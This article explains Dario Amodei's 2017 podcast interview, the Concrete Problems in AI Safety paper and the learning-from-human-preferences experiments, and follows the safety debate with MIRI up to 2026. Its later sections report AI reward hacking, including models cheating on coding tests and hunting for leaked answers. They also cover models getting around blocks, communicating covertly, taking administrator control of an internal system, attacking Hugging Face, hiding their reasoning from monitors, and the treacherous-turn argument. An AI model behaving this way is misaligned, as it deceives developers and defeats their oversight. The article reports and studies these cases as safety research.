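# Dario Amodei's 2017 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

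## Amodei, OpenAI and the 2016 paper behind the interview

The third episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, is a 98-minute interview with Dario Amodei. He then worked on safety at the research laboratory OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, one of its main competitors. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers, published the episode on 21 July 2017. Robert Wiblin, the charity's director of research, interviewed Amodei at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. About three weeks earlier, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had released a paper on training AI systems from human preferences. The podcast was new, and Wiblin apologised for the sound on his end and said he was still working out what podcasts were good for.

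Much of the interview draws on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Amodei went through it quickly, and some of what he said is hard to follow for listeners who don't know the paper.

### From biophysics to OpenAI

Amodei trained as a physicist. For his doctorate at Princeton, he applied models from statistical physics to networks of neurons in the brain, then used techniques from physics and electronics to take measurements that could test those models. He then did a postdoc at Stanford's medical school. He told Wiblin that he had studied the brain because he wanted to understand intelligence. By the time he finished, AI had begun to work in a way it hadn't when he started, and building parts of an intelligence seemed a better way to understand it than "studying the messiness of the brain".

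In late 2014 he went to the Chinese search company Baidu, where he helped lead development of Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. In 2015 he moved to Google Brain, which was then Google's main research group for neural networks, and around July 2016 he joined OpenAI. OpenAI introduced him in *Team update August*, which listed Deep Speech 2 and the safety paper as his main work. He said he joined because OpenAI had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research.

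### OpenAI in the summer of 2017

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI was a nonprofit about 18 months old with about 55 staff. He thought its research agenda was very close to DeepMind's, but that OpenAI was smaller and more selective. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, with a third member due within weeks. *Team update*, by Tang, Clark and Brockman, listed Christiano among former interns joining full-time. Later in the interview, though, Amodei said that "three or four" people were doing technical safety work.

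He would not give a budget, but he named the main donors: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gave through his foundation, Good Ventures. Wiblin wrote in his introduction that the laboratory had "$1b at their disposal". That was never true in any practical sense, as most of the billion never reached the nonprofit as donations. The number goes back to the launch, when Fortune (2015) reported $1 billion in donations, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of $13.8 million in 2016 and $33.2 million in 2017, against spending of $11.2 million and $28.7 million. Contributions from 2016 to 2020 add up to about $133 million. This fits OpenAI's later account, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*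 (2024), that it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

One of OpenAI's larger donations came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that advised Good Ventures. In March 2017, a few months before the interview, it recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year (Open Philanthropy 2017). If the first instalment arrived in 2017, it made up about 30 percent of OpenAI's contributions that year. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were building advanced AI at the front of the field with top researchers, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description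 best.

In the same document, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also wrote that its judgement of OpenAI and DeepMind rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, but did not say which ones it had asked. Two of its advisers worked at the laboratory receiving the grant, where their own team could grow. Open Philanthropy put all this in writing at the time, which counts in its favour, but podcast listeners heard only that Moskovitz was a donor.

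Wiblin also asked what the name "OpenAI" meant. Amodei, who was not there when the founders chose it, understood it to mean that the benefits of the technology should reach everyone and not only the owners. He said some people had misread it as a reference to open-source software, while others had thought for a while that the plan was to build a human-level AI without safety precautions and give everyone a copy.

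The first reading had some basis, though. When OpenAI launched, Fortune reported that it would make any advances publicly available. Open Philanthropy recalled disagreeing with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. It noted that OpenAI's later statements had moved towards this view. Amodei was describing OpenAI's position by 2017, and its structure and funding have changed a good deal since.

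### The terms Amodei used

Machine learning means fitting a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the data include the correct answers. Engineers show a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) many pictures labelled "dog", "cat" or "computer", and a training procedure adjusts those values until the network's labels match the ones provided.

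In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, learns without being given the correct answers. It acts in an environment, the environment changes, and it acts again. A reward function scores what happened as a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Amodei's example was the board game Go, where the reward for a good move may come only when the game ends, many moves later. He favoured this approach because a person's long projects, such as getting a degree or raising a family, also involve years of interacting with the world, and he told Wiblin that no other paradigm came close to capturing that.

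"Objective function" is the wider term for whatever a machine learning system has to maximise or minimise. A speech recogniser's objective might be the share of words it gets right, and a reinforcement learning agent's is its total reward.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do. Amodei said he preferred the term to "superintelligence" because nobody knew whether machines would far exceed human ability, but he was confident that AGI would eventually arrive.

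### What counts as an accident

Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems* at Google Brain with his colleagues there, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, and with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, John Schulman of OpenAI and Christiano, who was then at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real AI systems. A designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it does harm that nobody intended. They excluded deliberate misuse from the definition and set aside privacy, fairness and attacks by outsiders as related subjects.

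"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. In the first kind, the designer writes down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. In the second, the designer knows the right objective but can check it only rarely because each check takes substantial resources, and the system extrapolates wrongly from the few checks it gets. In the third, the objective is right, but the system learns badly because it has too little data, badly chosen data or a model too simple for the job. On the podcast, Amodei described only two groups and included the second kind with the wrong objectives.

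Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling the paper's five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. The early reception was warm. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper as a milestone, although she had given detailed feedback on it. Praise from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist known for dismissing long-term fears about AI, is better evidence that the paper appealed to people who didn't already agree with it. Amodei quoted Etzioni as saying "These are the right people asking the right questions" in Ariel Conn's August 2016 interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*.

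### The wrong objective

Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example throughout the paper. Suppose its designer rewards it for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Only moving the box earns a reward, so the robot loses nothing by breaking the vase, and the quickest path may go through it. They called this the problem of negative side effects. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance.

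They therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment, which proved hard to define. The simplest version measures how much the room has changed since the start. A robot trained that way would resist all change, including changes made by the people who work there. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still, which isolates the changes the robot caused. But standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy. The outcome also depends on how the programmer describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as a constant feature or as constant change.

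Another idea was to penalise an agent's influence, measured by its empowerment, which is how much information its possible actions carry about what happens next. But empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control rather than the size of its effects. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent either presses it or does not.

The other problem in this group is reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more of them. A designer who notices that good cleaning usually uses a lot of bleach might reward bleach consumption, but the robot can then pour the bottle down the drain. Economists know this last pattern as Goodhart's law, the principle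 that a measure stops being a good one once people make it the target.

Amodei and colleagues listed about ten partial defences but did not claim that any of them solved the problem. Capping the reward, for example, stops an agent from chasing extremely large payoffs, but it does nothing about the robot with its camera off. They also noted that research on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, and asked for experiments that would produce the behaviour.

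OpenAI came across a good example of a faulty reward function by accident that autumn. The laboratory had built Universe, software that let agents play thousands of browser games by reading the pixels on the screen, including a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Amodei described what happened in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The team assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing performance and put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for racing games.

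The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where, instead of finishing the race, it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Amodei also told Wiblin that the targets gave the boat a speed boost, so circling made it faster and faster.

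The loop was, as Amodei said, "the correct solution" to the problem the agent had been set, and nothing in the training had malfunctioned. He concluded that a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and that a person can read a reward function, feel sure of what it means and still be wrong about what it will lead to.

The boat example is limited evidence because it comes from a single game, whose makers designed the scoring for people who already wanted to win the race. Clark and Amodei said that imperfect measures often work well, but did not indicate how often they fail. The stronger part of the evidence is that specialists in reinforcement learning made the mistake. They had looked at the score, thought it a fair stand-in for racing and built it into their own tests.

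Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. The agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. It could learn a common-sense reward from many similar games, though what it learned from games with little penalty for leaving the road would be a bad guide in more dangerous settings. People could also judge its behaviour as it learned, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The 2017 human-preferences paper tested that last idea.

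### An objective too costly to check

The problem of scalable oversight (Amodei said "scalable supervision" on the podcast) arises because human judgement takes time. The real objective for the cleaning robot might be how happy the owner would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody will do that after every training run, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Relying on that check encourages side effects and reward hacking that a thorough inspection would have caught.

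The paper's example is a cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost mobile phones. The robot could always get this right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but no one would buy a robot that did that. Amodei gave Conn's listeners a harder case, a concert ticket, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday but valuable if it is tomorrow. He was fairly optimistic about cleaning robots and meant the example to illustrate how fine-grained human preferences are.

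Amodei and colleagues proposed studying the problem through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but the experimenters judge it on all of them. The agent could learn from the scored episodes alone, but very slowly. To learn faster, it has to work out which easily checked signs predict the true reward and when to trust them. It might find, for example, that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the detailed inspection well, and that a check for visible dirt predicts that answer. For a first experiment, they suggested a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown in a random 10 percent of episodes. The aim was to see whether the agent could learn nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode.

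### Harm from the learning itself

An agent that only repeats what has worked so far never finds anything better, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this problem safe exploration and describes it as arguably the most studied of the five. Engineers often program safeguards by hand. For instance, a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground can switch to a fixed routine that gains height. This works when the dangers are few and known, but much less well for an agent running a power grid. Other approaches let the agent explore in simulation, or only in regions where it can recover from any mistake, such as high above the ground.

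Amodei and Wiblin discussed four of the problems, and Wiblin referred listeners to the Future of Life Institute interview for the rest, including safe exploration. In Conn's transcript of that interview, Amodei compared the robot to a child who has never touched a stove.

The fifth problem, distributional shift, got much more of his time. It arises when a system faces situations unlike its training data. A robot that learned on factory floors might bring harsh chemicals into an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Such systems can perform badly, and they are often just as confident when they are wrong. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a system to often do well on the new data and to detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

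One standard technique estimates how a system will perform when the distribution of inputs in use, q, differs from the distribution of training inputs, p. Engineers weight each training example x by q(x)/p(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. The estimate becomes too noisy to use when p and q are far apart. The technique also assumes that the right answer for any given input stays the same, which engineers can't verify without labelled data from the new setting, and they usually don't have that data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes this as especially bad for safety, since a false assumption could lead to silent failures.

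Amodei told Wiblin that a speech recognition system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech transcribes Americans perfectly but does terribly with a British or Indian accent. He was illustrating a pattern and gave no error rates. The paper reports a similar failure that some of its authors had seen themselves, in which systems trained on clean speech made confident mistakes on noisy recordings. More varied training data helps, as Amodei said, but not with accents that nobody thought to collect.

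His other example was Google's photo-labelling software, which in 2015 tagged a photograph of a Black person as a gorilla. Google apologised. Amodei remembered this as happening while he was at Google, though he was still at Baidu that summer. He blamed the training data, saying at one point that most of its photographs of people showed white people and at another that all of them did. The weaker claim is enough for his argument. He also blamed the algorithm, because the network gave no warning that the picture was unfamiliar. He had told Conn's listeners the year before that a better system would have detected that the picture resembled nothing in its training data and been very careful about labelling it.

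## The case for starting safety research early, and the experiment that tested it

Amodei's 2016 paper drew many of its examples from a cleaning robot, but he was also thinking about AGI. He had known the AI safety community's work for a while, and he told Wiblin he wasn't happy with how its members expressed their ideas. They discussed AGI in terms of utility functions and incentives, so abstractly that he suspected many unstated assumptions, and he found little in their work that anyone could act on. Mainstream machine learning researchers, meanwhile, largely thought AI safety was about machines turning on their creators.

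Nobody could study AGI directly in 2017 because it didn't exist yet. Amodei proposed looking for problems that have both a weak and a powerful version, testing solutions on the weak version, and updating them as systems become more powerful. His main example was distributional shift. The weak version is Google's photo-labelling mistake. In the powerful version, an AGI trained in simulation enters the real world and accidentally breaks things. He compared this approach to reinforcement learning, where the same framework covers both walking across a grid and playing Go.

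He gave his reason as "a magic of empiricism". He thought long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality, and he was suspicious of any research without experimental feedback because "it's really easy for people to fool themselves". He was open to formal methods, and imagined future systems in which neural networks choose the steps of a logical argument and the logic has mathematical guarantees. But he thought that work would go better once people knew how it fitted with current systems.

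He also conceded that powerful systems almost certainly have problems that weaker systems don't, and said he had little confidence that anyone could identify them yet. His own work, he said, might turn out to be irrelevant to AGI. In that case he would have done some machine learning research, and safety work would have had to wait anyway. If his work did carry over, the head start would be very valuable.

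One risk of starting safety research early is that it could make AI more useful, and so speed up its development, without making AGI any safer. Amodei told Wiblin that his work might accelerate progress a little, though he thought the effect was probably minor. The introduction to the 2017 preferences paper describes the method both as a step towards safety and as something that could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

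### What his colleagues and MIRI doubted

Many people at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run but did not know whether anyone could work on it yet. When the preferences paper came out, some told Amodei that they now saw what he meant. Others said that it was machine learning work and that they couldn't see how it connected to AGI. Their objection is fair, because every engineer wants a system to do what its users ask, and if companies would do the work anyway to improve their products, calling it safety research adds little. Amodei's reply was to write another paper and show more of the connection.

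The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which approached the problem mainly through mathematics and formal logic, worried instead that a weak system can behave well for reasons that stop holding once it becomes powerful. The entry *Context disaster* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia closely associated with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out this argument in detail. Its example is an AI built to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only make people smile by doing its work well. Later it learns to make them smile by tickling them, and the programmers block that. Later still it learns that heroin would also make them smile.

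To state the argument formally, let V be what people really value, with zero as the value of never running the AI, and let U be what the AI maximises. Among the few plans open to a weak AI, the one with the highest U may have a V above zero. Among the many plans open to a strong AI, the one with the highest U may have a V below zero. The result can therefore become harmful without any malfunction, simply because the AI has more plans to choose from. Searching for the highest U also tends to find plans where U overestimates V, and a wider search makes this worse. Patching early bad behaviour doesn't help much if the patch blocks one route but leaves the underlying tendency in place.

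In that case, the AI and its programmers both expect a good outcome at first. In what *Context disaster* calls a treacherous turn, the programmers still expect one, but the AI already knows that its aims differ from theirs and behaves well until they can no longer correct it. Yudkowsky, in a reply quoted in *Context disaster*, compared this to a business deal. Someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help you tell whether he is honest, however many you collect, because a con man would hand them over too.

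MIRI therefore wanted theory first. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued for foundational work on agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". The disagreement was public by the time MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* pointed readers to a post on why its researchers and Christiano were taking different approaches.

Open Philanthropy looked closely at both sides of the dispute and ended up supporting both. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records an October 2017 recommendation of $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, up from $500,000 the year before. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, but a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", and it now thought there was a real chance that the research would prove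 extremely valuable. Its scepticism rested partly on advice from its technical advisers, who had included Amodei and Christiano that spring, so it may not have been an entirely independent judgment on the dispute.

The con-man argument is strongest against evidence from the outward behaviour of a system that understands its testers. No system Amodei could train in 2017 understood its testers, so his experiments could neither confirm nor refute the argument.

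### Learning a goal from comparisons

The experiment Amodei described to Wiblin addressed reward hacking and scalable oversight. A short program can check who has won a game of chess, but nobody can write one that checks whether an assistant has been helpful, because a simple rule leaves out most of what people want and a long one will contain mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the rule with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour a person will prefer.

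The training runs in a cycle:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and the software records what it does.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or impossible to compare.
3. A training procedure adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices made so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

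The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. Let R1 be the sum of those numbers over clip 1, and R2 the sum over clip 2. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If R1 is 2 and R2 is 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the two sums matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win in a similar way. If the person picks clip 1, the prediction was fairly good and the reward model changes little. If the person picks clip 2, the error is about four times as large by the measure used in training, and the reward model changes more.

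Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random, because people make careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71. They also trained three reward models at once and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this way of choosing clips crude, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

### What the experiment showed

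The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to grade the result. With 700 human comparisons, the agent nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though its training was less stable. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the agent learned better from human judgements than from 700 automatic ones based on the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

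Training on human comparisons gave mixed results across seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips people compared were confusing. Each result from human comparisons comes from a single training run, so small differences from the results with automatic judgements mean little.

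The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no ready-made reward existed. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, though Amodei remembered "a few hundred" and about 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that the team had spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, and that the resulting backflip was much less elegant. The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so this part of the experiment is little evidence of how well outsiders would do.

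Two failures are at least as informative. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the rallies went on forever. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. In the other failure, a robot meant to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

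Both failures support Amodei's position on method, because they appeared in a running experiment and the team could correct them within the same project. The gripper failure also supports MIRI's position. The robot fooled people without any awareness of doing so, because training on human approval had rewarded it for looking right. The white lines removed one way of looking right without being right, but training still rewarded the robot for looking right.

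### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI began adapting the method from simulated robots to language models in 2019. People compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips, and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices with the same formula, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that score well. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, that November. By then the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

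The work did carry over to far more capable systems, which settles that part of Amodei's argument with his colleagues. But his colleagues were right that the work was machine learning, since it helped turn language models into products that a great many people wanted. Amodei had expected his work to speed up AI only a little, if at all, which looks like an underestimate in this case.

The old failure also appeared in newer models. Rogero's review for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), describes an episode that OpenAI explained in April 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained later models on the resulting answers, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

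### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Goblins are harmless, but more serious cases come from training on tasks with automatic checks, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published results for a task on which a model hacked the reward 80 percent of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. Asking the model to use only the methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95 percent, and no wording METR tried brought it below 70. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* describes a smaller test of five models, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often against instructions, while Anthropic's Opus 4 hacked less than the older Claude 3.7.

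The 2026 figures in Rogero's review are no better:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80 percent of the time on an early version of one coding benchmark.
- Cursor, a maker of coding tools, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. It judged that in 63 percent of the successful ones, the model had looked up a known solution.
- The research group Transluce looked at records of real coding sessions and found cheating that it classed as severe in nearly 2 percent.

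These percentages measure different things and don't form a trend. Rogero also works for one side of the old dispute, but he reports evidence that doesn't fit that side's position. Two of the comparisons he cites found that more capable models generally hack more, each with one company's models as an exception, and another found that they hack less. Under MIRI's argument, hacking should rise more clearly with capability.

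Its prediction about patches has held up better. When developers of the Chinese model Qwen blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. The worst case came in July 2026. OpenAI's models had spent over two months exploiting an internal system. They first used it to pass messages to each other, and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It removed their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

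In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models search for leaked answers when none are available. He gave Claude Opus 4.8 and several Chinese models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, removed every later version of the code and cut off the network. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. The models looked in the project's history, then the raw storage beneath it, then the rest of the disk. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and he does not take it as a sign of intelligence. Amodei's colleagues would have said something similar. But Gui counts some fairly innocent commands as cheating, such as listing installed header files, which an engineer might do honestly when the task is to fix missing headers. And a learned shortcut that persists after the leak is gone is still a problem for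 whoever runs the model.

Anthropic's study of November 2025 bears most directly on the dispute. Its researchers found that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so anyone who had tested the model only by chatting with it would have been wrongly reassured. This strongly supports MIRI's warning against judging a system by its behaviour in one setting. Yet Anthropic learned it from an experiment on a system it could still correct, and the same research produced a partial remedy. If developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed, the bad behaviour spreads much less. Nobody understands well why this works, and it has known gaps. Amodei was right that the weak versions of these problems would be worth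 studying, but the evidence so far doesn't show that solutions to them will hold for much stronger systems.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticised the 2016 paper on different grounds. They compared three of its problems with real cases and concluded that the causes lay mostly in how companies and people used the technology. In one case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had a way to check on its drivers, but managers rarely used it, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

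Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser that IBM built for a Houston hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to use, and it could not adjust when evidence from four patients was enough for a new drug to change lung cancer treatment. No doctor trusted the system enough to use it on real patients.

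A handful of chosen cases can't show how often organisations are the main cause. But Raji and Dobbe take Amodei's empiricism further than he did, because they wanted safety research to start from real accidents rather than imaginary robots. The Hugging Face attack fits their account well. Better reward functions might have prevented it, but the company might also have prevented it by noticing within two months what its models were doing, or by stopping training when it found out.

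### Looking inside the network

When Wiblin asked what the 2016 paper had missed, Amodei named transparency, now usually called interpretability, the study of why a neural network does what it does. It could reveal when a system was doing the right thing for the wrong reasons and would therefore do the wrong thing in other situations. His co-author Olah had worked on Deep Dream, which generates the image that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Amodei called the field "urgently important" but said he didn't know how it would improve safety. Even if researchers understood every unit, there would be too many to read, and they would still need a way to use that knowledge to correct bad behaviour.

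Some of that has since happened. In 2024 Olah's team at Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity inside a Claude model that roughly match concepts, and showed that strengthening one of them changes what the model does. When the team strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known errors of reward models, then asked four teams, who weren't told this, to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so interpretability doesn't fully explain their success.

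MIRI's side had asked for this kind of evidence. The con-man argument applies to outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky conceded that people might learn something by monitoring an AI's thoughts and recording the first intention to hide them. Developers now do a rough version of this by reading the notes that models write while they reason, which is easier than interpreting the network. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, models wrote an explicit rationale in their notes in 72 percent of reward hacking episodes. But when developers penalise models for what they write in these notes, the models can learn to hide their reasoning and continue reward hacking.

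## What Amodei expected from AGI: benefits, dangers and timing

Amodei worked on safety because he wanted people to build AGI and have it go well. He told Wiblin that human intelligence has given us sanitation, flight, medicine and every other technology, but stays roughly fixed. A machine that matched or exceeded it would improve the source of all those technologies. He thought that if people pushed AI far enough, they could end disease and perhaps war, and gain far more control over their own biology. He admitted that this sounded "a little utopian". He might have helped to cure some disease by working in biology, but AI felt to him more like getting to the root of the problem.

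### How fast 100,000 AGIs could move science

Wiblin raised the common criticism that people who expect AI to fix everything are nerds who overrate thinking. Amodei answered by imagining that someone builds an AGI tomorrow and, because it is software, makes 100,000 copies. He said Einstein and von Neumann discovered far more than their colleagues, and nobody knows the upper limit of such ability. The copies might scan everyone's brain into a computer and extend life indefinitely within days, or they might just be "more humans to talk to".

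He could see several reasons for the slower outcome. Scientists have already made many of the easy discoveries. Biology may need data that only experiments can supply, and machines could run experiments faster, but living tissue takes time to react. He guessed that machines "could probably make things happen pretty fast", but he didn't think anyone knew what they were talking about on this question. When Wiblin, who trained as an economist, pointed out that data on recessions arrive slowly however clever the analyst is, Amodei agreed. He thought an AI might never understand the present economy but still be able to design a better one.

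He returned to the question in October 2024 in a long essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, highlighted the essay's central idea, the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes the limit. Amodei's list of possible limits was close to the one he had given Wiblin: data, the speed of the physical world, the complexity of some systems, and people's laws and habits.

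In 2024 Amodei added a numerical estimate: powerful AI could speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into the 5 to 10 years after it arrived. *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as, among other things, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and Amodei imagined millions of copies of it. By September 2026 he was counting from the present instead, writing that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years".

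The tenfold figure is an informed guess. Bottlenecks can explain why progress wouldn't be a thousand times faster, but not why it would be ten times faster rather than two. Amodei knows more biology than most people in AI, but he now sells the product whose benefits he is estimating. His 2017 claim was more modest and is easier to defend.

### Accidents and misuse

In 2017, Amodei feared that AGI could cause larger versions of the accidents described in his 2016 paper. People might specify its goals badly, or it might be unreliable. He said self-driving cars had been 99.9 percent safe for almost a decade and needed to be 99.999 percent safe, which would mean one failure in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000. He didn't say whether he was counting trips, miles or decisions, so the figures only illustrate the gap between a system that nearly always works and one that people can trust.

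He expected AGI to be harder still, because it would act in a much wider range of situations and could do a lot of harm quickly. An AGI put in charge of the stock market before it knew how to run one might cause damage that took a long time to undo. The most extreme fear, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was that an AGI could destroy humanity, and Amodei saw no reason in principle why that couldn't happen.

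He also worried that a safe AGI might serve the wrong people, such as a "disturbed individual" or an organisation or state whose aims conflicted with humanity's.

Nearly all of this reappears in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the long essay on risk he published that January. It covers AI systems with aims of their own, small groups using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and large actors using it to impose totalitarian rule. He counted AI companies among the large actors to watch. The clearest addition is massive job loss, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put among the essay's main warnings. In 2017 Amodei had treated automation as a short-term policy question that plenty of other people were already thinking about.

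Amodei's tone had also changed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he disliked the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024, which he thought exaggerated and close to religion or science fiction. But he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023.

### Is catastrophe the default?

Amodei told Wiblin that people at places like MIRI thought catastrophe was the default outcome, or almost unavoidable, or avoidable only by solving "some incredibly hard math problem". He didn't generally agree with any of these views, but he thought catastrophe was possible and worth taking seriously even if unlikely.

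MIRI's argument starts from the idea that a system much more capable than people will get what it aims for. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, and only a narrow range of aims leaves room for people. Engineers have no precise way to train a system to have one of those aims, and if they fail with a strong enough system, they don't get a second attempt. MIRI has not softened this view since. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

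Amodei's answer has barely changed either. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he repeated his old complaint about hidden assumptions, this time about the argument that training will inevitably make models seek power. He thought people were mistaking that argument for a proof. He accepted a weaker version, in which models develop dangerous aims in stranger and less predictable ways.

They disagree about whether there will be warnings that people can learn from. Amodei's confidence is reasonable if failures grow gradually, because engineers can then correct each one before a fatal one occurs. But a long record of corrected mistakes gives no reason for confidence if the first serious failure comes from a system that nobody can switch off.

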